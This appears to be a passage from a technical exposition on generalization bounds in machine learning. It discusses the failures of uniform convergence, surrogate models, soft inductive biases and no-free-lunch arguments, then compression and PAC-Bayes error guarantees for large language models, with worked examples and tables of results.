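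The project began with a different observation, about bounds that use the size of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on the MNIST digits, one image at a time, until 99 percent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the training set size n increased, the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The bounds multiply such quantities together and divide by √n. The multiplied quantities grew faster than √n, so the bounds rose while the test error fell. The table uses their fitted rates to show the effect of 16 times as much data.

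| Network | Test error multiplied by | Norm-based bounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one image per update | 0.30 | at least 6.6 |
| Five layers, 32 images per update | 0.30 | about 0.53 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.38 | about 0.83 |

With the sample size fixed at 16,384, using fewer images per update lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Recentring the bounds would not help, because the distance between the weights learned from two independent training sets also grew with n. Nagarajan and Kolter considered another explanation, that networks inflate their outputs near the training images without changing the boundary between classes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence that this was the cause.

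The linear example shows how weights can grow without doing harm. Each training example adds its own noise vector to w₂, so the length of all the weights together is about 6√n, while the margin on the training examples stays at 36. A standard norm-based bound is proportional to

(length of the weights × length of an input) / (margin × √n).

This is about 0.94 for every n, even before we multiply by the constant in the bound. But the part of the weights that grows is almost perpendicular to any new input, so it hardly affects predictions.

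Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks combine a simple rule, which determines most predictions, with many tiny fluctuations around the training data. They do not claim to prove this for networks in general, and they leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Analysing a nearby model instead

The third classifier in the first table, with only the signal weights, suggests a way around the problem. It has only a few adjustable numbers, so a uniform bound works well for it, and its predictions are almost always the same as the trained classifier's. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this idea into a general method. For a trained model h and a substitute q, which they call a surrogate, they split the expected gap of h into three parts:

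E[R(h) − Rₙ(h)] = E[R(h) − R(q)] + E[R(q) − Rₙ(q)] + E[Rₙ(q) − Rₙ(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The other two terms measure how much the models differ in true and empirical risk, and bounding them requires a separate argument.

Their classification example resembles Nagarajan and Kolter's. An input is a string of, say, 40 bits, and the label says whether at most half of them are 1. Flipping every bit gives the opposite input, which has the opposite label unless exactly half the bits are 1. The method is artificial because the correct rule is built into it. Its classifier is wrong only on inputs that are outside the training sample and are the opposite of a training input. With 1,000 training examples, its true risk is below one in a billion. But if we replace every input in the sample with its opposite and label it by the correct rule, we get an equally typical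 sample on which the classifier is almost certainly always wrong.

The substitute replaces the first k bits of each training input with random bits, redrawn for every prediction. It makes a mistake on a flipped training example only if the redrawn bits match the original ones, which has a probability of about one in a million for k = 20. Its average true risk is the same as the original classifier's. For 1,000 examples, the inequality that Negrea and colleagues prove limits the original classifier's expected gap to 0.7 percentage points if k = 20 and to 25 points if k = 15, but it is vacuous if k = 10. If the substitute replaced all 40 bits, it would no longer depend on the data. Negrea and colleagues point out that the decomposition is then a tautology, because the gap they want to explain reappears unchanged as one of the parts.

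Negrea and colleagues also apply the method to linear regression with more features than examples. The trained model is the one with the smallest weights that fits the data exactly, including the noise in the labels. The substitute is the model that would fit the same inputs if the labels had no noise. Nobody can compute it from real data, but it is useful in a proof. They prove that uniform convergence holds for these substitutes if the data are Gaussian, the signal is bounded, and the features satisfy a condition called "benign" in earlier work. Under this condition, the features have many weak directions, over which the fitted noise can spread with little effect on new predictions. They originally claimed the result under a slightly weaker condition, but corrected it after another researcher found an error.

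Nagarajan and Kolter had considered removing the noise weights from their classifier. They accept that the reduced classifier has a good bound, but argue that this doesn't fully explain why the original predicts well. Negrea and colleagues state that uniform convergence explains only part of the result in their approach. In the linear example, the rest of the explanation is a calculation showing that w₂ rarely changes the prediction for a new input. That calculation is easy here because we know the distribution of the noise.

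### Bounds in one direction and bounds for exact fits

A safety guarantee only has to rule out that a model's true risk is much higher than its empirical risk. The classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's proof has a gap in the other direction, with a very high empirical risk on S′ and a true risk close to zero. They acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a bound that only limits how far the true risk can exceed the empirical risk. But they say that existing proofs essentially bound the gap in both directions and are not easy to make purely one-sided.

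Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, explain why the same argument can never exclude a one-sided bound. If a method reliably produces models with a low true risk, we can take the set of all its low-risk outputs. No model in that set can have a true risk much higher than its training risk, so a one-sided bound holds. We can't use this bound to prove that the method works, because we have to know that the risks are low before we can choose the set.

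Zhou and colleagues study a regression problem in which a few features carry signal and a very large number are junk. The outcome contains noise with variance σ², so no model can have an expected squared error below σ². The model with the smallest weights that fit the data exactly uses the junk features to fit the noise. Its expected squared error still approaches σ² as n grows, if the total variance of the junk features, λ, grows more slowly than n.

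Two-sided bounds fail here too. Among all models with weights no larger than the fitted model's, the largest gap between sample error and true risk grows without limit. Even among only the models that training produces, reversing the junk features gives a gap of at least 3σ². This is easiest to see when there is no signal, so the outcomes are pure noise. A model trained on the reversed sample then predicts the negative of each original outcome, so its error on each is twice the noise. Its average squared error on the original sample is therefore 4σ², while its true risk is σ².

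Zhou and colleagues therefore look only at models that fit the sample exactly, as in the noise-free bounds for the hospital's classifiers. If the weights may be up to α times as long as the shortest ones that fit, the largest true risk among these models approaches α²σ². A model with weights 10 percent longer than the shortest thus has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. As α approaches 1, the bound approaches σ², the best possible risk.

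The square comes from a short calculation. The shortest weights that fit the sample have a squared length of about σ²n/λ, so weights up to α times as long can add about (α² − 1)σ²n/λ to the squared length. If they still fit the sample, they can differ from the shortest weights only in directions that the sample leaves undetermined, where the features have a variance of at most about λ/n. Multiplying the added squared length by this variance gives an extra risk of up to about (α² − 1)σ², on top of the σ² that no model can avoid.

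Neither condition is enough alone, since some models with short weights fit badly and some exact fits have very long weights. The constants also matter, because an earlier general inequality for exact fits has a factor of 200,000 log³(n) where Zhou and colleagues need exactly 1. They get the factor of 1 for linear regression with Gaussian features, letting the number of junk features go to infinity for each n.

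A bound for Nagarajan and Kolter's example would need similar precision. The classifier that uses only w₂ fits the sample but does no better than chance on new examples. With weights only 6 percent longer than the trained classifier's, it would have the same margin. A bound based on exact fit and weight length must distinguish these two lengths to show that the trained classifier does better than chance.

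### How fast the bounds and the risk shrink

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, compare both kinds of bound with the true risk for a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training only adjusts the output weights. The outcome is a linear function of the input, with or without noise. Yang and colleagues derive formulas for the limit in which the numbers of input coordinates, hidden units and examples grow in proportion. They consider the network that fits the data exactly with the smallest output weights, and bounds for all networks whose output weights have a squared length at most a fixed multiple of that network's, such as 1.5 times.

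The table shows the effect of having 100 times as many examples per input coordinate in very wide networks. With noise, the figures are the risk or bound minus the noise variance.

| Quantity | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for all networks with small weights | falls by a factor of 10 | grows by a factor of 10 |
| Bound for those that also fit exactly | falls by a factor of 100 | stays about the same |
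| True risk of the fitted network | falls by a factor of 10,000 | falls by a factor of 100 |

With noisy labels, the squared length of the weights must grow in proportion to the sample size n, because the network fits the noise in every example. Yang and colleagues find that the first bound is roughly proportional to this squared length divided by √n, so it grows like √n. Restricting the bound to exact fits stops the growth, but the bound still can't be used to show that the excess risk goes to zero. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result that a fixed α above 1 leaves an extra risk of (α² − 1)σ² at any sample size.

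Both bounds correctly predict that the risk falls as the network gets wider. The comparison depends on two technical assumptions about random matrices, which Yang and colleagues expect to hold but do not prove. They found the rates by fitting straight lines to values of their formulas on a logarithmic scale.

### Preferences among models

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the puzzle comes from using the wrong part of the theory. Bounds based on the VC dimension penalise a class for every model it contains. Wilson recommends keeping a very flexible class but preferring some of its models to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. In one of his experiments, a degree-15 polynomial with larger penalties on higher powers did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, on all three problems and at every sample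 size he tried.

The corresponding guarantee is a union bound with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, we give every model h in a countable class a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow the bound for h to fail with probability P(h)δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all models at once,

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

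If a model's weight is 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits needed to describe it, then with 50,000 examples the half-width is 8 percentage points for a 1,000-bit model and 83 for a 100,000-bit model. The formula does not include the size of the class. Wilson concludes that frameworks of this kind, including PAC-Bayes bounds, have always been able to explain why large networks predict well. A network that fits real images can have a short description, unlike one that has memorised random labels.

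He also argues that large networks tend toward simple solutions even when the training method doesn't favor them. Among the weight settings that fit the data, those that predict well fill a much larger volume than those that don't. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and got test results competitive with ordinary training.

But the inequality does not help with Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier. Its proof also gives a two-sided bound if we replace 1/δ with 2/δ, so their argument about reversed noise applies. In at least 90 percent of samples, the half-width for the trained classifier must be almost 1, whatever weights P(h) we chose beforehand. The classifier contains the noise of all 1,000 examples, and no choice of P(h) could have favoured that particular noise. If we remove the noise weights, a short description is enough and the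 bound becomes useful. Wilson's approach, like the method of Negrea and colleagues, therefore works for a simplified version of this classifier.

### Why expect a good model in the class?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that even a tight bound would not ensure good predictions. A small class prevents overfitting, so its models do about as well on new data as on the training data, but if none of them is good, they do badly on both. A flexible class with soft preferences among its models does contain a good one, but then the guarantee against overfitting is useful only if the preferences suit the problem.

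Their example is a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. We know that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and want to know its value at 0. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, fits these observations and gives 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the remainder taken after division by 19, also fits them and gives 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and for each possible value at 0, 19¹⁵ of them take that value. This is a "no free lunch" theorem. Without an assumption about which functions are more likely, the data give no information about the function's values at unseen inputs.

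Choosing a small class does not supply that assumption. The functions of the form ax + b include the obvious guess, and those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b include the other one. Each class has 361 members, so a bound that depends only on the number of models is the same for both. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is also a learning problem, and the same theorem applies to it.

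Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring functions that a short program can compute given all the information we already have. They prove that another method can predict better than this ideal method only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. No computer can carry out the ideal method exactly, and they offer only preliminary evidence that current AI systems approximate it.

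Sterkenburg agrees that the theory offers no absolute justification, but defends a conditional one. Someone who wants a guarantee of finding nearly the best model in a class has a reason to choose a class with a small VC dimension, because the guarantee is then stronger for the same amount of data. The guarantee is relative to the class, so prior knowledge must limit how far we simplify. The argument concerns classes, not individual models, and does not assume that the truth is simple. In a preliminary paper from October 2025, Sterkenburg extends it to methods that choose among classes by accepting a slightly worse fit to get a simpler class. He also points out that with uniform convergence, training error is probably close to true risk, so if we chose a poor class, we will probably notice and can try another.

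Wilson's inequality is also valid whatever the preferences. If they don't suit the problem, every model that fits well has a small weight P(h) and a wide bound, so the guarantee is weak but still true. All three accounts are therefore compatible with the same theorems. Wilson mainly explains why we can trust a simple model once we have found one that fits. Ebtekar and colleagues ask why we should expect to find one on a new problem. Wilson answers that real data tend to have short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that past experience cannot ultimately justify this expectation, and that a description's length depends on the language we choose.

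### Finding a good model without ranking the class

In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the classifiers with signal weights w₁ and −w₁ both make no errors on the sample, so their training errors don't show which is better. Gradient descent still returns the one that predicts well because of how it combines the examples. All 1,000 examples push the signal weights in the same direction, while their noise vectors point in unrelated directions. A bound based on training errors does not account for this.

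We can detect the difference with the same sample by leaving out one example, training on the other 999 and testing on the one left out. Its noise vector is no longer part of the weights, so its margin drops from 36 to about 4, which is still positive. If we do this for every example, gradient descent will usually make no mistakes in 1,000 tests. A method that trains in the same way and then reverses the signal weights will have margins of about −4 and get practically every test wrong. Both methods have zero empirical risk when we train and test them on the full sample.

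## Error guarantees for language models

Large language models have so many parameters, often billions, that a bound based on the VC dimension cannot rule out any error rate. Researchers have still proved that some of these models predict text better than random guessing. Their proofs use the inequality behind Wilson's soft preferences, in which each model's half-width depends on a weight P(h) fixed before seeing the data.

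### From a weight to a file length

The half-width comes from giving each model h a share P(h)δ of the allowed failure probability. In its one-sided form, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of failure for one model to exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for ε gives

ε(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If k models share the weight equally, ln(1/P(h)) is ln k, as in the one-sided version of the bound for the fifty medical-image networks.

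To give a model described in b bits the weight 2^(−b), we need a fixed file format in which no valid file is the beginning of another. The weights then add up to at most 1. To see why, suppose we write a file by tossing a fair coin for each bit and stop as soon as the bits form a valid file. The chance of producing a particular file of b bits is 2^(−b), and each attempt produces at most one file, so these chances add up to at most 1. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, show that any format can meet the condition by adding 2 log₂ b + 1 bits, which is 27 bits for a file of 8,000 bits.

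Suppose the mail provider trains a network with 10 million weights on a million labelled messages. At 16 bits per weight, the file has 160 million bits and the half-width is 745 percentage points. The provider then starts again from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a known seed, trains only 2,000 numbers that jointly adjust all 10 million weights, and rounds each number to 4 bits. The file now has 8,000 bits and the half-width is 5.3 points. If this filter misclassifies 4 percent of the sample, its true risk is at most 9.3 percent. A file twice as long would have a half-width of 7.4 points, so it would improve the guarantee only if it reduced the error on the sample by more than 2.2 points.

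The provider must choose the format before seeing the sample, since a format designed afterwards could give any trained network a one-bit file. It can still pick 16 formats in advance and keep the best, because naming the one used adds only four bits. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of weights assigned to models corresponds to some format, in which the models with the most weight have the shortest files. A short file therefore shows only that a model suits the chosen format.

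*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that giving all prompts equal weight can make a bound vacuous, especially with few examples. For instance, a prompt of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 780 bits to encode under equal weights, which gives a half-width of 52 percentage points for 1,000 examples. If a language model fixed in advance can encode the prompt at 3 bits per token, the half-width falls to 23 points.

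### The PAC-Bayes bound

If the weights of a network can take any value in a continuous range, each exact setting usually has probability zero under P, and its half-width is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by limiting the average risk of a distribution Q over models. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, quote a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

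E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[Rₙ(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

P is again fixed before the data are seen, but Q may depend on them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one model h in a countable class, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same term that appears in the weighted union bound.

The divergence is small if the network predicts well with imprecise weights. Suppose P gives one weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q centres that weight on 0.5. If Q has a standard deviation of 0.1, this weight adds 1.9 to the divergence. If the network still predicts well with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight adds only 0.4. The guarantee covers a network that draws its weights afresh from Q for each prediction, not the network with the average weights.

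In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy chose Q by minimising the bound itself, and obtained informative guarantees for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Their method extended work from 2001 on networks with two hidden units. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied compression bounds to much larger image networks. A network compresses to a shorter file if it has fewer trained weights or stores them less precisely.

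### Whole documents as the sample

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4 bits. OpenAI's early GPT-2 models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and guessing among them at random gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. In this field, a guarantee is vacuous if it is no better than random guessing.

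Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first guarantees below that level for pretraining large language models. They counted each document as one example and averaged the loss over its tokens, because tokens in the same document depend on one another. The loss is infinite if the model gives the correct token a probability of zero, so they limited it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. If that share is 10 percent, the loss cannot exceed 18.9 bits.

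They trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. Their compression method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights. Training can change each selected weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, a technique called LoRA. A fixed random projection determines all the thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, so the file needs to contain only this list. The table shows the results for the network with 124 million weights, in bits per token.

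| Restriction during training | Guaranteed loss | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| None | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The guarantee covers the compressed network with smoothed predictions. That network predicts far worse than the unrestricted one, and often writes ungrammatical text.

For Lotfi and colleagues' networks, which have 124 to 849 million weights, the guaranteed loss varies only between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, without a steady trend. The guaranteed share of wrong predictions shows no clear trend either, although they also report that larger networks get better guarantees. They thoroughly tuned the settings only for the smallest network, so better tuning might have improved the guarantees for the larger ones.

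### Single tokens as the sample

A data set contains far more tokens than documents, so counting tokens instead of documents allows much longer files. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, even though tokens are not independent. For each token, they compare the model's loss with its average loss if the source redrew that token after the same preceding text. Given the earlier tokens, the difference has an expected value of zero, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, like the path in the proof for cut-offs. Azuma's inequality bounds a martingale as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms. Splitting δ unequally among the models then extends the bound to all of them.

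This guarantee is narrower than the one for documents because it covers new continuations of the texts in the data set, not new texts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity it bounds is still relevant because many different tokens can follow most texts. They estimated this quantity for GPT-2 models, using another language model in place of the true source, and found a correlation of 97.9 percent with accuracy on other tasks. The comparison involved only four model sizes, so the correlation is weak evidence.

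With 9 billion tokens, SubLoRA's extreme compression was no longer worthwhile. It gave a guarantee of 10.49 bits, while a less restrictive way of building the weight matrices gave 7.65. Rounding the weights of the published GPT-2 after training gave 7.61, and the rounded model still wrote fluent text. The researchers also rounded the weights of LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, to 2 bits each and calculated guarantees using Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

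| Rounded model | Data set | Guaranteed loss (bits) | Guaranteed share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.14 | 56.2% |

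(Another table in the paper gives 6.39 bits for the largest model, but the error rates in that row match the chat version.)

The guarantees get worse as models get larger because the files get longer while the data set stays the same. At 2 bits per weight, the half-width for the share of wrong predictions is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The guarantees differ by only 9 points, which implies that the larger model's error rate on the data was about 5 points lower.

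### Data that grow with the model

In practice, developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi and colleagues study the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, about 20 tokens per weight. They also replace Azuma's inequality with one that takes the variability of the loss into account. For a model with N weights stored at b bits each, trained on D tokens with a vocabulary of V, the complexity is roughly C = (N/D) × b × ln 2. The guaranteed loss, now in natural logarithms, is

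training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from rounding,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies beyond what the model itself expects, and √(2C) pays for the smoothing.

Their illustration uses V = 50,000, b = 3 and C of about 1/9. The extra terms add up to about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits). With a training loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits), the model's loss is guaranteed to be at most about 5.5 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for random guessing. Azuma's inequality with the same C would add about 3.1 nats instead of 1.8. The largest term, C ln V, depends on the number of weights per token, not on the size of the model.

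Finzi and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of openly published models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, rounding each weight to 4 bits. They left out the 12-billion-weight model because the rounding failed. For the rest, the guarantee improved with size, in line with the training loss. Most of the extra terms stayed constant, while the variability of the loss and the loss added by rounding shrank. The guarantee again applies only to the rounded, smoothed model and to continuations of the training text.

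The space needed to store every weight may overstate how much a model has learned from its data. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate this amount by adding up how much higher the loss on each token was during training than under the final model. For the Pythia models, this total grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. The method gives worse guarantees than rounding at the sizes they tested, but they expect it to overtake rounding at around 20 to 30 billion weights. Part of the calculation is an estimate rather than a strict limit, so the results are less secure.

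### Fine-tuned models and uncompressed originals

If a pretrained model is fixed before the sample is drawn, the file only needs to contain the changes from further training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, using tasks whose answers a program can check. The sample for each subject consists of between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts.

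They trained a teacher with a fairly large set of changes, trained a student to imitate it using far fewer parameters, and then rounded each of the student's parameters to one of five values. The bound depends only on the student's file, so the teacher's size doesn't affect it. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so in the proof they draw all the random numbers in advance. This makes each answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model.

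The student's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy. The formula for the guarantee would give gaps of this size for a file of about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy, but the guarantee does not cover the teacher.

Bazinet and colleagues extend a guarantee from a compressed model h to an original model f. Whenever f makes a mistake, either h also makes one or the two disagree. The true risk of f is therefore at most the true risk of h plus their disagreement rate, which we can estimate from fresh unlabeled examples. A version of this argument for a different loss covers two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The loss cannot exceed 0.18.

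| Original model | Guarantee for the compressed model | Guarantee for the original | Original's loss on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.010 |

The GPT-2 classifier did slightly better than DistilBERT on the test data but had a much weaker guarantee, because its compressed version matched its predictions less closely.

Another approach measures complexity by the features a model uses internally. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports error guarantees of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B. Random guessing gives errors of 15.62 and 17.97 bits, respectively. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the guarantee for GPT-2 became vacuous.

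### Which models the guarantees rank

An upper limit on a model's risk that is below the risk of random guessing is enough to show that the model has learned something beyond its sample. Ranking two models requires an upper limit on one model's risk that is below a lower limit on the other's. We can get a lower limit by applying the same inequality in the other direction, which gives Rₙ(h) − ε(h) with a slightly larger ε(h).

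Some pairs of networks in these experiments pass this test. Suppose the networks in the document experiment had about the same loss on the training text as on the validation text. The network with only a random projection then has a true loss of at least about 13.1 bits, which is above SubLoRA's upper limit of 12.12 bits, so SubLoRA is better. The network with only LoRA has a lower limit of about 9.3 bits, so we cannot use the guarantees to rank it against SubLoRA. We also cannot rank it against the unrestricted network, whose interval has a half-width of about 66 bits.

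In their token experiments, Lotfi and colleagues compare another such pair, GPT-2 and a table of token frequencies that ignores the preceding text. The table's loss is guaranteed to be at most 11.3 bits. Because the table's file is so short, its true loss can hardly be below 10.5 bits, which is well above GPT-2's upper limit of 7.61.

The guarantee is more useful for the Qwen student, whose guaranteed accuracy exceeds the original model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points, depending on the subject. If the original model is independent of the prompts, its accuracy measured on 4,096 of them has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the student is better in all four subjects. But the prompts come largely from public data sets, and Qwen's developers may have used some of them for training. The original model would then depend on the sample, and the proof would no longer apply.

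Ranking models only by their upper limits can put a worse model ahead of a better one. The smallest of the three GPT-2 models has the best guarantee, but it does worst on all eight language benchmarks that Lotfi and colleagues list, according to published results for the unrounded models. Lotfi and colleagues also conclude from the guarantees that training LLaMA2 for chat makes it worse at predicting text. For the 7-billion model, the upper limit is 4.28 bits before chat training and 4.54 after, but the half-width is around one bit, so the guarantees alone don't establish that the model got worse.

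Bazinet and colleagues' method can bound the difference in error rate between two models even when neither has a useful guarantee of its own. They showed that storing the weights of their review classifiers at 4 bits changes the true error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. This bound may be all a developer needs to know before switching to the smaller version, although it doesn't show which version is better.

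Models are much easier to rank with a held-out set, because the half-width of the resulting interval does not depend on the models' file lengths. With the smoothing described above, fewer than 100 held-out documents would be enough to prove that the unrestricted GPT-2 network is better than the SubLoRA version, although the SubLoRA version has the better guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also give a version of their bound for fresh prompts, which covers both the teacher and the student. Its margin is 2.4 points with 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each.

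Held-out labels gave the best result even in Bazinet and colleagues' own comparison. For an image network with a test error of 5.8 percent, the method using a compressed model guaranteed an error of at most 35.1 percent. Training a second network on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest lowered the guaranteed limit for the original network to 17.4 percent.
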